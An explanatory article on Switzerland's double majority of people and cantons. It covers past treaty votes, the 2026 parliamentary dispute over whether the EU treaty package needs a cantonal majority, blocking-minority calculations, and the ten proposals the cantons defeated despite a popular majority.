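None of the ten cantonal defeats concerned a treaty, but most of the current argument about the cantonal majority does. The voting rule is fixed for constitutional amendments, whereas for a treaty parliament sometimes has to choose between the popular and the double majority. By then, its members have seen polls that suggest how the vote would turn out under each rule.

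### What the constitution requires

Article 140 lists treaties to join two kinds of body. Members of an organisation for collective security promise to act together against an aggressor, and the institutions of a supranational community can make law that binds the member states directly.

Article 141 makes a wider group of treaties subject to the optional referendum. It covers treaties that Switzerland cannot terminate, that involve joining any other international organisation, or that contain important legal rules or require new federal laws. Lesser treaties do not go to a vote.

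Voters introduced the first referendum on treaties, an optional one, in 1921, and the provision on collective security and supranational communities in 1977. Parliament has also put treaties to the people and the cantons when no article required it, which lawyers call a mandatory referendum *sui generis* ("of its own kind"). This has happened three times, according to cash.ch's *EU-Paket soll laut Ständerat Volk und Ständen vorgelegt werden*: for the League of Nations in 1920, for a free trade agreement with the European Economic Community in 1972 and for the European Economic Area in 1992.

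| Vote | Treaty | Majority needed | Yes share | Cantonal votes, yes to no | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | League of Nations | Double, by decision of parliament | 56.3% | 11.5 to 10.5 | Accepted |
| 1972 | Free trade with the EEC | Double, by decision of parliament | 72.5% | 22 to 0 | Accepted |
| 1986 | United Nations | Double, under the constitution | 24.3% | 0 to 23 | Rejected |
| 1992 | European Economic Area | Double, by decision of parliament | 49.7% | 7 to 16 | Rejected |
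| 2000 | Bilaterals I with the EU | Popular | 67.2% | 21 to 2 (no legal effect) | Accepted |
| 2002 | United Nations | Double, under the constitution | 54.6% | 12 to 11 | Accepted |
| 2005 | Schengen and Dublin | Popular | 54.6% | Fewer than 12 (no legal effect) | Accepted |

Only one of the three *sui generis* votes, that of 1992, took place when the constitution already listed the treaties that need the double majority. Parliament had no rule to follow in 1920, but in 1992 it added a case to an existing list, which is harder to justify. It would be doing the same if it called such a vote today.

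### The League of Nations, 1920

The victors of the First World War founded the League of Nations to settle disputes between states and to punish aggressors with joint sanctions. They chose Geneva as its seat. The sanctions were the main difficulty for Switzerland, which was neutral. In February 1920 the League's Council exempted the country from taking part in military sanctions but not economic ones.

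The government, with Giuseppe Motta as foreign minister, campaigned for membership in the League of Nations. The Social Democrats saw the League as a club of victorious capitalist powers. Many conservatives in German-speaking Switzerland feared for Swiss neutrality and disliked Germany's exclusion.

On 16 May 1920, Switzerland voted to join the League of Nations by 416,870 votes to 323,719. The French-speaking cantons were overwhelmingly in favour, with more than nine in ten voters in Vaud saying yes, while Zurich and many other German-speaking cantons voted no. The cantonal result was 11.5 to 10.5, the smallest majority possible with 22 cantonal votes. If any canton on the yes side had voted no, even one with half a vote, Switzerland would have stayed out of the League despite a popular majority of 93,151.

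### The European Economic Area, 1992

The European Economic Area (EEA) extended the single market of the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, to neighbouring non-member countries. These countries would adopt the market's rules, well over a thousand legal acts, without a full vote on new rules. The EEA was not a supranational community in the strict sense, so the constitution did not clearly require the double majority. The government and parliament still put the treaty to the people and the cantons because of its political and economic importance.

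In May 1992 the government also applied for talks on joining the European Community. This helped opponents, led by Christoph Blocher of the SVP, present the EEA as a first step towards membership.

On 6 December 1992, voters rejected the treaty by only 23,836 votes, with 1,786,708 against and 1,762,872 in favour on a turnout of 78.7%, but the cantons rejected it by 16 to 7. Only the six cantons with French-speaking majorities and the two Basels voted yes.

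The double majority therefore did not change the outcome, but it would have been a very high barrier. Zurich (48.5% yes) and Bern (47.6%) came close to approving the treaty, but winning both would have given it only 9 of the 12 cantonal votes it needed. The next closest cantons were Zug, Solothurn and Aargau, and only about 40% of Aargau's voters had said yes. If support had risen by the same number of points everywhere, the EEA would have needed close to 60% of the national vote to pass.

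### The United Nations, 2002

In 1986 voters rejected membership of the United Nations by three to one, and no canton accepted it. Citizens tried again in 2000 with a popular initiative, which the government and parliament supported. The initiative added a short transitional article to the constitution, which provides that Switzerland joins the UN and authorises the Federal Council to apply.

Nobody could dispute the voting rule this time, because the proposal was a popular initiative. The UN, whose Security Council can order sanctions and military action, also counts as an organisation for collective security.

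On 3 March 2002 the initiative won the popular vote by 1,489,110 to 1,237,629. The cantons accepted it by 12 to 11, again the smallest majority possible. If one more canton with half a vote had voted no, the initiative would have failed despite its popular lead of 251,481 votes.

Three years later, on 5 June 2005, the Swiss voted on the Schengen and Dublin agreements with the EU, which ended routine passport checks at the borders and coordinated the handling of asylum claims. The yes share was again 54.6%, which was enough because an optional referendum requires only a majority of voters. Blick's *59-Prozent-Schock für die Euroturbos* (2026) reports, from an unpublished study by the research firm Sotomo, that the agreements would have failed if a cantonal majority had also been required. Support was less well spread across the cantons than in the earlier vote.

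### The package of 2026

After the EEA defeat, Switzerland negotiated agreements with the EU on individual subjects. The first group, the Bilaterals I, included the free movement of persons, and the second included Schengen and Dublin. The government calls the latest package the Bilaterals III.

Negotiators worked on the EU treaty package from March to December 2024. It comprises 18 agreements and protocols, two joint declarations and 94 EU legal acts. Guy Parmelin, who held Switzerland's rotating presidency, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed most of it in Brussels on 2 March 2026 (Watson's *Ständerat tritt nach langer Debatte klar auf EU-Vertragspaket ein*). The "stabilisation" part updates existing agreements. Switzerland would continually adopt new EU law in the fields they cover, and an arbitration tribunal would settle disputes, following the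 EU Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law. Three new agreements concern electricity, health and food safety.

The Federal Council sent the package to parliament on 13 March with an explanatory report of 1,086 pages. Moneycab's *Bundesrat übergibt EU-Vertragspaket dem Parlament* counts three new laws and changes to 36 existing ones, 15 of them substantial. The government split the treaties into four decrees, one for the stabilisation part and one for each new agreement, and proposed the optional referendum for all four, so up to four popular votes are possible.

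### The government's case for a popular majority

The Federal Council justified its choice by arguing that Article 140 does not apply, because the package involves joining neither an organisation for collective security nor a supranational community. It would make an exception only if a treaty seriously interfered with Switzerland's internal structure or fundamentally changed the direction of its foreign policy. According to cash.ch's *Ständerat will keine vorgezogene Abstimmung über Kompass-Initiative*, the government concluded that the package does neither.

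The second half of that test is fairly easy to apply. The package continues a policy that voters have supported since 2000, and the Bilaterals I and II both went to a vote under the optional referendum. The first half is harder to settle because it depends on how much the continual adoption of EU law would change the work of parliament, the courts and the cantons.

The Federal Office of Justice, the government's legal department, concluded that the constitution does not allow a mandatory referendum on the EU treaties even as an exception, and stressed that this was a legal rather than a political assessment. The Federal Council accepts that unwritten exceptions exist but denies that the EU treaties qualify for one.

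Supporters of the popular majority can also cite failed attempts to extend the written list. In 2012, three-quarters of voters and every canton rejected a popular initiative that would have required the double majority for treaties in all important fields. A later government bill would have written the exception for treaties of constitutional rank into Article 140, but the National Council refused to take it up. These refusals are evidence against a general extension of the double majority. They are weaker evidence against requiring it for a single exceptional treaty, since people could oppose a broad new rule and still expect parliament to consult the cantons in a rare case.

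### Stefan Schmid's way around the dispute

A committee of the Council of States held a public hearing with experts on whether a popular majority was enough. The experts disagreed, and one of them, the lawyer Stefan Schmid, proposed a route that did not depend on an unwritten rule.

His argument starts from Article 121a of the constitution, which voters narrowly accepted in 2014 as an SVP initiative against mass immigration. The article requires Switzerland to manage immigration autonomously and forbids treaties that conflict with it. Schmid thought the package contradicted the constitution, particularly by widening the right of EU citizens to live in Switzerland. If he is right, Switzerland has to amend the constitution to approve the treaties, and every amendment needs the double majority.

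The State Policy Committee of the Council of States took up the idea as a transitional article. *Kommissionen fordern Volks- und Ständemehr für das EU-Paket*, on cash.ch, lists its three provisions. The first approves the package and authorises the Federal Council to ratify it, much as the UN article did in 2002. The second exempts the stabilisation agreements from the immigration article. The third settles what happens when the agreements conflict with the constitution or a law. The laws implementing the treaties could take effect only if the people and the cantons accepted the article.

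The National Council's State Policy Committee agreed in May by 15 votes to 10. A minority objected that the treaties and the implementing laws could then not go to voters as one package, which might endanger the compromise on wage protection that had won the unions' support. They also asked why people who considered a referendum *sui generis* constitutional now wanted an amendment as well. Finally, they doubted that the treaties conflicted with the immigration article, since they expected the new rules to bring only a few dozen additional people.

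The last objection addresses Schmid's central argument, but numbers alone do not settle it, because a treaty right that few people use can still conflict with a constitutional duty to control immigration. However, Switzerland has kept the existing agreement on free movement since 2014 without amending Article 121a, and parliament implemented the article in 2016 without the quotas it calls for. Anyone who accepts that practice has less reason to insist on an amendment for a modest extension of the agreement.

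### Parliament divides

The first vote on the question was indirect. The Kompass popular initiative would require the double majority for all treaties under which Switzerland adopts important legal provisions. Because of its retroactive clause, it could also apply to treaties that voters had already accepted. In March 2026 Martin Schmid, an FDP member of the Council of States from Graubünden who did not side with the government on this point, wanted to hold the vote on the initiative before any vote on the EU treaties. He argued that voters might otherwise accept the treaties under one rule and then adopt another that put them in question again.

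Benedikt Würth of the Centre party replied that initiatives often conflict with bills already before parliament. He cited individual taxation, where a vote on the law was days away and his own party's opposing initiative came later. He did not want initiatives to derail parliament's plans. Watson's *Ständemehr für Abstimmung über EU-Verträge* (2026) describes him as the only speaker from the chamber to oppose the motion, yet it failed 22 to 23.

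The State Policy Committee adopted its draft article on 30 June by 7 votes to 6. It kept the referendum *sui generis* as a fallback in case the full chamber rejected the draft, according to La Télé's *Accords Suisse-UE* (2026).

On 30 September, after almost four hours of debate, the Council of States rejected the optional referendum by 23 votes to 17, with 3 abstentions, and then approved a referendum *sui generis* by nearly the same margin. It also approved the draft constitutional article, so it sent the National Council two ways of requiring the same double majority.

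Two committees of the National Council then recommended opposite courses. On 16 November the State Policy Committee voted 14 to 11 for the double majority. cash.ch's *Nationalratskommission will Volks- und Ständemehr für EU-Paket* describes the four options the committee had considered. The committee had supported the constitutional article in May but now preferred the referendum *sui generis*, and it wanted a simultaneous vote on the implementing laws, which need only a popular majority. It rejected a compromise under which the Swiss would have voted first on the Kompass initiative, whose result would have set the majority rule for the treaties.

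Two days later the Foreign Affairs Committee, which is in charge of the package, voted 15 to 10 for the optional referendum and rejected the constitutional route by 16 to 8 with one abstention, according to La Télé's *Accords avec l'UE* (2026). The minority argued that the package gravely affects the country's internal structure. That is the government's test for an exception, so both sides applied the same standard and disagreed about whether the package met it.

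| Route | Majority needed | Legal basis | Support in parliament by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional referendum | Popular | Article 141 | Foreign Affairs Committee of the National Council |
| Referendum *sui generis* | Double | Unwritten, used three times | Council of States, State Policy Committee of the National Council |
| Transitional article | Double | Article 140, as a constitutional amendment | Council of States |

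At the start of December 2026 the National Council had not yet decided, and it planned six days of debate from 7 December. The Council of States had not scheduled time in its winter session to settle differences between the chambers, so Parliament cannot finish before the end of the year. That probably rules out a popular vote in June 2027. Because national elections follow that autumn, cash.ch's *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket* gives 2028 as the expected year of the vote.

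### What the cantonal majority would cost the treaties

Economiesuisse, the main business federation and a supporter of the package, asked Sotomo what share of the national vote the treaties would need to win a majority of cantons as well. The researchers compared the yes share in each canton with the national one in the most important votes on Europe since 1992 and in June's vote on the ten-million limit, and estimated that the treaties would need 59%. Blick, which obtained the study, stresses that this is a statistical extrapolation and not a forecast. Economiesuisse has shown the study only to its board and management. At the end of October, Kleinschmidt (2026) reported in *Neue Zahlen zu den Bilateralen III* that other calculations put the figure at nearly 58%.

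Both are well above the usual rule of thumb of about 55%, which Blick's *EU-Debatte* gave on the day of the Council of States' vote. The responsible business initiative of 2020 would have needed about that share. The estimates differ because the EEA had very large majorities in the French-speaking cantons, and votes beyond 50% in a canton don't help win more cantons.

That pattern may not hold in 2028. In an October survey of 1,113 people by the market research firm MIS Trend, 41% of German speakers and 39% of French speakers supported the package, according to Blick's *Accords avec l'UE*. If opinion no longer divides along the language border, the votes of 1992 and 2000 are a weaker guide. The UN vote also passed with less than 55%, so the threshold is a range.

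The polls nevertheless suggest that the choice of rule could decide the outcome. In June the polling institute Leewas asked 26,205 people, of whom 46% supported the package and 40% opposed it, a yes share of a little over 53% among those with an opinion. The MIS Trend figures give a yes share of about 58%, but more than a quarter of German speakers and more than a third of French speakers were undecided. The treaties would win the popular vote with either share, but at 53% they would probably fail in the cantons, and at 58% the cantonal vote would be close.

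### Principle and calculation

In the September debate, supporters of the double majority based their case mainly on the importance of the treaties. Heidi Z'graggen, a Centre member from Uri, called the package a de facto partial integration into the EU's legal area, with Switzerland taking on duties and rules without the equal say that member states have. Andrea Caroni of the FDP thought a cantonal majority would strengthen the treaties' legitimacy and remove all constitutional doubts.

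Legitimacy is important for a treaty meant to last. If a treaty passed with 52% of the vote but lost in most cantons, its opponents would keep contesting it, and the Kompass initiative already gives them a way to do so. But the same reasoning would apply to any important law. The law on individual taxation lost in the cantons in March but still passed, because it met the constitution's requirement for such a law.

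On the other side, Carlo Sommaruga, a Social Democrat from Geneva, said the constitution is clear about when a cantonal majority is necessary and that the package meets none of the conditions. Tiana Angelina Moser of the Green Liberals called the demand for one arbitrary and "pure political calculation". Daniel Jositsch, an independent from Zurich, dismissed it as a *Buebetrickli*, a schoolboy trick to defeat the treaties by making approval harder.

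Positions on the double majority appear to follow positions on the treaties only in part. The SVP, which rejects the package, was the only group in the Council of States to vote as a bloc for the double majority. On the left, which supports the package, only Mathias Zopfi, a Green from Glarus, voted for the double majority. But 23 members voted for it in total, and only 15 had voted against taking up the package two days earlier, so at least eight of the 23 had not opposed the package at that stage.

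Apart from Zopfi, those members came from the Centre and the FDP. Blick suggests that some may support the treaties in public while making them harder to pass, with the 2027 elections in mind. They may also believe that a change of this size needs the cantons' approval. Blick is just as critical of the treaties' supporters, who may care less about constitutional principle than about making the treaties easier to pass.

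The public is split along similar lines. In the Leewas survey, 43% thought a popular majority was enough and 39% wanted the cantons to decide as well. blue News' *Befürworter der Bilateralen III liegen zurzeit vorne* (2026) reports that support for a double majority prevailed among people close to the SVP and the FDP. Among SVP sympathisers, 79% opposed the treaties.

No court will settle the dispute, because Article 189 of the constitution bars appeals to the Federal Supreme Court against acts of parliament unless a law provides for them, and no law does so here. Ordinary majorities in the two chambers therefore decide whether the cantons have a veto over a treaty outside the written list. If the double majority applies and the treaties win 54% of the voters but fewer than 12 cantonal votes, they will be the first treaties the cantons have defeated against a popular majority. If only a popular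 majority is needed, the same result will pass them, though the Kompass initiative could still give the cantons a say afterwards.

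## How few voters can block, and what the ten defeats have in common

If the estimates of 55% to 59% are right, opponents of the EU treaties would need a little over 40% of the vote to defeat them in the cantons. The blocking minority, the smallest share of voters who can stop a proposal by voting no, is much lower under the double majority rule, at about 9%.

### The smallest possible blocking minority

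A proposal fails when cantons with 11.5 of the 23 cantonal votes reject it, and a canton rejects it when just over half of its voters vote no. Opponents therefore need the fewest votes when they win narrowly in small cantons and cast none elsewhere.

Let v be the number of voters in a canton and V the number in the whole country. Among all groups of cantons with at least 11.5 cantonal votes, take the group G with the fewest voters. The blocking minority B is then

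B = (sum of v over the cantons in G) ÷ 2V

To find G, the table ranks the cantons by voters per cantonal vote and adds them up from the smallest, using the valid ballots from the responsible business initiative of November 2020.

| Canton | Valid ballots, rounded | Cantonal votes | Ballots per cantonal vote | Cantonal votes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzell Innerrhoden | 5,000 | ½ | 10,000 | 0.5 |
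| Glarus | 10,500 | 1 | 10,500 | 1.5 |
| Uri | 12,000 | 1 | 12,000 | 2.5 |
| Jura | 21,000 | 1 | 21,000 | 3.5 |
| Obwalden | 13,000 | ½ | 26,000 | 4 |
| Nidwalden | 16,000 | ½ | 32,000 | 4.5 |
| Schaffhausen | 33,000 | 1 | 33,000 | 5.5 |
| Appenzell Ausserrhoden | 20,000 | ½ | 40,000 | 6 |
| Zug | 43,000 | 1 | 43,000 | 7 |
| Neuchâtel | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 8 |
| Schwyz | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 | 9 |
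| Graubünden | 60,000 | 1 | 60,000 | 10 |
| Thurgau | 77,000 | 1 | 77,000 | 11 |
| Basel-Stadt | 60,000 | ½ | 120,000 | 11.5 |

The figures for Jura, Neuchâtel and Basel-Stadt are estimates based on the size of their electorates. The others come from the official result that the Bundesrat certified. If all three estimates were wrong by a tenth, the calculated share would change by about a quarter of a percentage point.

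The last row does not follow the ranking. Solothurn would come next after Thurgau, with 82,000 ballots for a full vote, but only half a vote is still needed, and Basel-Stadt can supply it with fewer people.

Together the fourteen cantons cast about 470,000 ballots. Half of that is 235,000, or 9.2% of the 2.56 million valid ballots in the country. Sager and Vatter also get about 9%, by counting everyone entitled to vote. If only these 235,000 people voted no, a proposal with almost 91% of the popular vote would fail on a tie of 11.5 to 11.5.

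### Zurich and Appenzell Innerrhoden

People usually describe the inequality by comparing the two extremes. Schuler (2021), in the regional newspaper *Willisauer Bote*, put the number of eligible voters in the canton of Zurich at over 950,000. Appenzell Innerrhoden had 12,467 in March 2026, according to the canton's *Eidgenössische Volksabstimmung* (2026). Its voters share half a cantonal vote, which is equivalent to about 24,900 people per full vote, so each has at least 38 times the weight of a voter in Zurich. The ratio of the two electorates is 76, but that ignores the half vote. For Uri, which has a full vote, Schuler puts the ratio of voting weights at over 35.

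Other sources give different ratios. Sager and Vatter gave 44 to 1 in 2013, probably because they counted all residents, including foreigners and children. The Staatspolitische Kommission's *Parlamentarische Initiative (Gross Andreas)* (1995), a committee report printed with the National Council's debate on it, gives 38 to 1 for 1995 and 11 to 1 for 1848. Oscar Fritschi, who spoke for the committee, told the chamber that the large and small cantons had stopped drifting apart in recent years. The ratio has hardly changed since then.

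The ratio between the extremes is also a poor guide to the size of the blocking minority. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Votation no 55* lists the eligible voters of every canton for a vote in November 1898, when there were 22 cantonal votes and 11 were enough to block. The thirteen cantons with the fewest voters per cantonal vote together had exactly 11 cantonal votes and 157,252 of the country's 734,075 eligible voters. Half of those 157,252 voters made up 10.7% of the electorate.

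A voter in Appenzell Innerrhoden then had 16 times the weight of one in Zurich. That ratio has more than doubled, but the blocking minority has fallen by only about 1.5 percentage points, because it depends on the combined size of more than a dozen cantons. Geneva and Solothurn belonged to that group in 1898 but have since outgrown it, while Jura, which was not yet a canton, has joined.

The cantons overruled the voters once in the first 107 years of the federal state and nine times since. Sager and Vatter attribute this mainly to the uneven growth of the cantons. Over about 150 years, the population of Zurich grew fivefold, while that of Appenzell Innerrhoden stayed almost the same. They also mention that more votes now require the double majority and that it covers a wider range of matters. The blocking minority has fallen only slightly, which suggests that these two causes deserve more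 weight than Sager and Vatter give them.

### How many it took in practice

No actual blocking minority has been nearly as small as 9%, because opponents also live in cantons where their votes count less. In 1898, 101,780 voters, or 27.6%, opposed a federal power to unify criminal law. That was more than two and a half times the theoretical blocking minority. Uri, Schwyz, Obwalden, Nidwalden, Fribourg, Valais and Appenzell Innerrhoden all voted no, with 78.5% against in Uri, but together they had only 5½ cantonal votes. About 71% of the no votes came from cantons that voted yes, where they had no effect on the cantonal count.

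In a successful blockade, the actual blocking minority is the no voters who produced the cantonal votes needed to block. Sager and Vatter put it at under 18% of those who voted on the naturalisation article of 1994.

In the official result of 2020, about 615,000 people, or 24% of those who cast a valid ballot, voted no in a canton that rejected the initiative. Without Aargau, St Gallen and Lucerne, the other fourteen cantons that voted no would still have had exactly 11.5 cantonal votes, enough to block the initiative. About 349,000 people voted no in those fourteen cantons, just under 14% of all valid ballots. More than half of all the no votes, about 647,000, came from cantons that accepted the initiative, so they counted only towards the popular majority, which the opponents lost.

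When the cantons overrule the voters, a seventh to a quarter of the voters decide the cantonal result, but close to half of all voters have always voted the same way.

### The ten defeats

On 27 September 2026 voters rejected two more initiatives, one on neutrality and one on food. Watson's *Beide Initiativen scheitern am Ständemehr* (2026) has the cantonal majority in its title, but the projections Watson published that afternoon gave both initiatives less than 30% of the popular vote, so the number of cantonal defeats remains ten.

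| Date | Subject | Popular yes | Cantonal votes, yes to no | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 1866 | Weights and measures | 50.4% | 9.5 to 12.5 | Federal power in the new constitution of 1874 |
| 13 March 1955 | Tenants and consumers | 50.2% | 7 to 15 | Weaker controls extended until the 1960s; article on tenant protection in 1972 |
| 15 November 1970 | Federal finance order | 55.4% | 9 to 13 | Passed in 1971 with the tax ceilings and time limit restored |
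| 4 March 1973 | Education | 52.8% | 10.5 to 11.5 | Different article in 2006 |
| 2 March 1975 | Economic policy | 52.8% | 11 to 11 | Weaker article in 1978 |
| 27 February 1983 | Energy | 50.9% | 11 to 12 | Similar article in 1990 |
| 12 June 1994 | Culture | 51.0% | 11 to 12 | Article 69 of the constitution of 1999 |
| 12 June 1994 | Naturalisation | 52.8% | 10 to 13 | New attempt rejected in 2004; article for the third generation only in 2017 |
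| 3 March 2013 | Family policy | 54.3% | 10 to 13 | No article; childcare subsidies under ordinary law |
| 29 November 2020 | Responsible business | 50.7% | 8.5 to 14.5 | Narrower law in force since 2022; new initiative and government bill before parliament |

In eight of the ten defeats, the yes share was below 53%. The finance order of 1970 had the largest majority, at 55.4%. The Staatspolitische Kommission wrote in 1995 that the two majorities can in practice diverge only if the popular yes is between 50% and 55%. Fritschi added that at least 45% had always voted no, though the 1970 vote was already a slight exception, with 44.6% against.

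### Why the cantons overrule only narrow majorities

Suppose a country has two groups of cantons. The large cantons have 60% of voters and 9 cantonal votes, and the small ones have 40% of voters and 14 cantonal votes. All the cantons in a group vote alike, and support is 10 points higher in the large cantons than in the small ones.

If 52% of voters nationwide say yes, support is 56% in the large cantons and 46% in the small ones. The proposal wins 9 of the 23 cantonal votes and fails. If national support rises to 58%, the figures are 62% and 52%, and the proposal wins all 23.

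When support is g points lower in the small cantons than in the others, the small cantons accept once the national yes share exceeds 50% plus 0.6g. For a 10-point gap, that threshold is 56%.

| Difference between large and small cantons | National yes share needed to win the small cantons |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 53% |
| 10 points | 56% |
| 20 points | 62% |
| 30 points | 68% |

The small cantons could overrule a 70% majority only if support were more than 33 points higher in the large cantons than in the small ones. Swiss opinion rarely divides that sharply by canton size, because the same national parties compete in most cantons and every canton has voters on both sides. Even in Schwyz, where the responsible business initiative did worst, almost a third of voters supported it.

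In 2020 support was about 56.5% in the nine cantons that voted yes and 42.8% in the seventeen that voted no, a difference of nearly 14 points. Under the simple model, the initiative would have needed about 58% of the national vote to win the cantons, but if support had risen evenly everywhere, about 55% would have been enough. The model's figure is too high because small cantons do not all vote alike, and the initiative needed to win over only those closest to a yes majority.

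The threshold is highest when one region supports a proposal almost unanimously and the rest of the country is divided. The 1992 vote on the European Economic Area (EEA) followed this pattern, which is why the treaty would have needed close to 60% of the popular vote. A treaty or amendment that divided the country this way could still set a new record for the largest majority overruled.

### The kind of proposal matters too

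A proposal that narrowly wins the popular vote is defeated by the cantons only if it is also less popular in the small cantons than elsewhere. In September 2020, 50.1% of voters approved the purchase of new fighter aircraft, and according to the Swiss Federal Statistical Office, 18 of the 26 cantons said yes. That vote did not require a cantonal majority but would easily have reached one. Two months later, the responsible business initiative won 50.7% of the vote but only 9 cantons.

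The cash initiative of March 2026 won 9 of the 23 cantonal votes with 45.6% of the popular vote. The responsible business initiative won half a cantonal vote less, although its share of the popular vote was five percentage points higher.

Close results also explain why the rule was dormant for so long. Geschichte des Kantons Schwyz's *Eidgenössische Abstimmungen 1848-2012* lists several narrow popular majorities between 1866 and 1955, and the cantons accepted all of them. In December 1928 an initiative to preserve gambling in the casinos of tourist resorts won 51.9% of the vote and 14½ of the 22 cantonal votes. In March 1931 an amendment on the election of the National Council won 53.9% of the vote and 13½ cantonal votes. Neither proposal divided large cantons from small ones sharply enough for the cantons to overrule the voters.

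Since 1955 such conflicts have become more common. Besides the defeats, Sager and Vatter count more than half a dozen near misses in about 40 years, in which voters rejected a proposal very narrowly and the cantons rejected it clearly. The EEA vote is the best-known example. If 11,919 opponents had voted yes, the proposal would have won the popular majority but lost among the cantons by 7 to 16, the most lopsided count of any cantonal defeat.

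### Who blocks and who is overruled

Sager and Vatter counted how often each canton was on the winning side in the first nine defeats. Schuler updated the count for some cantons after the 2020 vote, and the counts for the others can be updated from that vote's results.

| Side | Cantons | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Schwyz, Aargau, Appenzell Ausserrhoden, Appenzell Innerrhoden | 10 of 10 |
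| Blocking | Lucerne, Uri, Obwalden, Nidwalden, Schaffhausen | 9 of 10 |
| Blocking | Glarus, Zug, St Gallen, Valais | 8 of 10 |
| Overruled | Zurich | 10 of 10 |
| Overruled | Jura | 5 of 5 |
| Overruled | Basel-Stadt, Ticino, Neuchâtel | 9 of 10 |
| Overruled | Basel-Landschaft, Bern, Geneva | 8 of 10 |

The thirteen cantons that blocked at least eight times together have 11 cantonal votes, half a vote fewer than a blockade requires. In 2020 they cast 30% of the valid ballots. Supporters of an amendment who expect to lose all thirteen must therefore win every other canton.

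Most of the blockers fit the usual description of small rural cantons, but Aargau, St Gallen and Lucerne do not. In 2020 each of these three cast more ballots than the average of about 111,000 per cantonal vote, so their voters have less weight in the cantonal count than the average Swiss voter. They still nearly always win. Without these three, the other ten cantons on the blocking side have only 8 cantonal votes. Voters in Jura and Neuchâtel have far more than average weight but have nearly always lost, because too few other cantons agree with them.

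Lucerne illustrates how a medium-sized canton ends up on the winning side. The historian Markus Furrer told Schuler that centre-right parties dominate the canton. Its capital is too small to outvote the countryside, unlike the cities of Zurich and Basel, and turnout is usually higher in the conservative rural areas. The political scientist Tobias Arnold noted that Lucerne is still much more divided than Schwyz or Uri. In 2020, 44% of its voters supported the initiative, but the canton's full vote still counted as a no.

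The historian Jakob Tanner told Schuler that the rural cantons also share interests, for example in low taxes and in attracting company headquarters. He named Zug, Glarus, Obwalden and Nidwalden as cantons that had joined the international competition for these headquarters. Such interests may help explain the 2020 vote, but hardly the votes on schools or culture. No single interest accounts for all ten defeats, but nine of the blocked proposals would have extended the federation's powers or freed them from limits. The tenth would have put new duties on business.

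The losing side has changed over time. In the 1970s it consisted mainly of big German-speaking cantons, while some French-speaking cantons were among the blockers. Geneva and Vaud voted no in 1970 and 1975, and Vaud and Neuchâtel did so in 1973. Since 1983 the four purely French-speaking cantons have voted yes in all five defeats, so the split now also follows the language border.

### When the cantons said yes and the people no

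The reverse has happened four times. Sager and Vatter list the first three, and the fourth was the 2016 vote on the taxation of married couples.

| Year | Proposal | Popular yes | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Proportional election of the National Council | 47.5% | Accepted in 1918 |
| 1957 | Civil defence | 48.1% | New article accepted in 1959 |
| 2002 | Initiative against abuse of the asylum system | 49.9% | Stricter asylum law accepted in 2006 |
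| 2016 | Initiative against higher taxes for some married couples | 49.2% | Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote in 2019; law on individual taxation accepted in 2026 |

The 1910 initiative would have given parties seats in proportion to their votes. The Catholic conservatives and the Social Democrats wanted this because the existing system favoured the ruling liberals. The initiative lost by 240,305 votes to 265,194. According to the Schwyz table, support rose from 41% at the first attempt in 1900 to 67% at the third in October 1918.

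Opponents objected to the 1957 civil defence article partly because it would have obliged women, who could not vote on it, to serve. The 1959 version made service voluntary for women. The other two proposals came from parties with strong support in the small cantons, the SVP in 2002 and the CVP in 2016.

In all four cases the popular yes share was between 47% and 50%. In the example with two groups of cantons, too, a proposal with higher support in the small cantons can win most of the cantonal votes before it wins half of the popular vote. However, while voters in the small cantons can stop a change that the rest of the country narrowly wants, they cannot push through one that it narrowly rejects.

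Each majority can thus only block an amendment, and the two have disagreed fourteen times. In ten of these cases, the cantons rejected an amendment that most voters had approved. One reason is that most amendments give the federation more tasks, and such proposals tend to be more popular in the large cantons.

### Does the rule prevent or delay?

Six of the ten blocked measures later passed as constitutional amendments that served most of their original purpose. On weights and measures, energy and culture, the new text gave the federation much the same powers as the blocked one. The finance order, the economic policy article and the education article came back with concessions to the cantons.

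Two others were later adopted only in part. Tenants got constitutional protection, but not the strict price and rent controls proposed in 1955. Naturalisation became easier for the third generation, but not for the second, which the 1994 article was meant to help. The two most recent defeats, on family policy and responsible business, have not led to a constitutional article so far, though ordinary laws have addressed some of the same issues.

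The delays for the six measures that returned varied widely. The finance order took seven months, the economic policy article three years, culture five years, energy seven and a half years, weights and measures eight years, and education 33 years. The median was about six years.

Sager and Vatter conclude, more harshly, that the cantons' veto stops reforms for good rather than just postponing them, and they cite the two defeats of 1994, on naturalisation and culture. The naturalisation article supports their claim, but the culture article does not. They say that no new article on culture had been proposed by 2013, but the constitution of 1999 already contained one. It is therefore more accurate to say that the veto delays reforms than that it prevents them.

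Whether a veto delays a proposal or defeats it can depend on where public opinion is heading. Support for a federal energy policy grew after 1983, partly because of the Chernobyl accident, so the veto only delayed the policy by seven years. Support for naturalising the second generation shrank. It had a popular majority in 1994 but not in 2004, when it would have failed even if only the popular vote had counted, so the delay became a permanent defeat for the people concerned.

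The cantonal majority has been most effective at preserving the cantons' veto. The finance order passed only in a version that kept that veto over federal taxes.

The proposals that came back later passed with much larger majorities. Their yes shares ranged from 59.2% for the constitution of 1999 to 85.6% for the education articles of 2006, and four of the six won every canton. Defenders of the rule can cite this as proof that it forces politicians to seek broader agreement. It did so for taxes and economic policy, where the government changed the text to satisfy its critics. Two of the six results are weaker evidence, because the powers over weights and measures and over culture were small parts of entirely new constitutions. Nobody knows how they would have done in a separate vote.

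### What parliament does not propose

Counting defeats measures only part of the rule's effect. The lower figure usually comes from the 1995 debate, in which Fritschi said that the cantons alone had stopped 8 of 300 proposals that needed the double majority, or not quite 3%. That understates the rule's importance, because the 300 include the many proposals that voters also rejected. The cantons can only overrule a popular yes, and they have stopped a higher share of the amendments that won one.

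Politicians may also adapt their proposals before anyone votes. Sager and Vatter argue that the rule has most of its effect this way, while parliament and the government are drafting, and affects the results only in exceptional cases. Their main example is Europe. They write that the cantons' clear rejection of the EEA in 1992 slowed the government and parliament for two decades and discouraged further steps towards integration. But a majority of voters also rejected the EEA, so the cantons cannot have been the only reason for caution.

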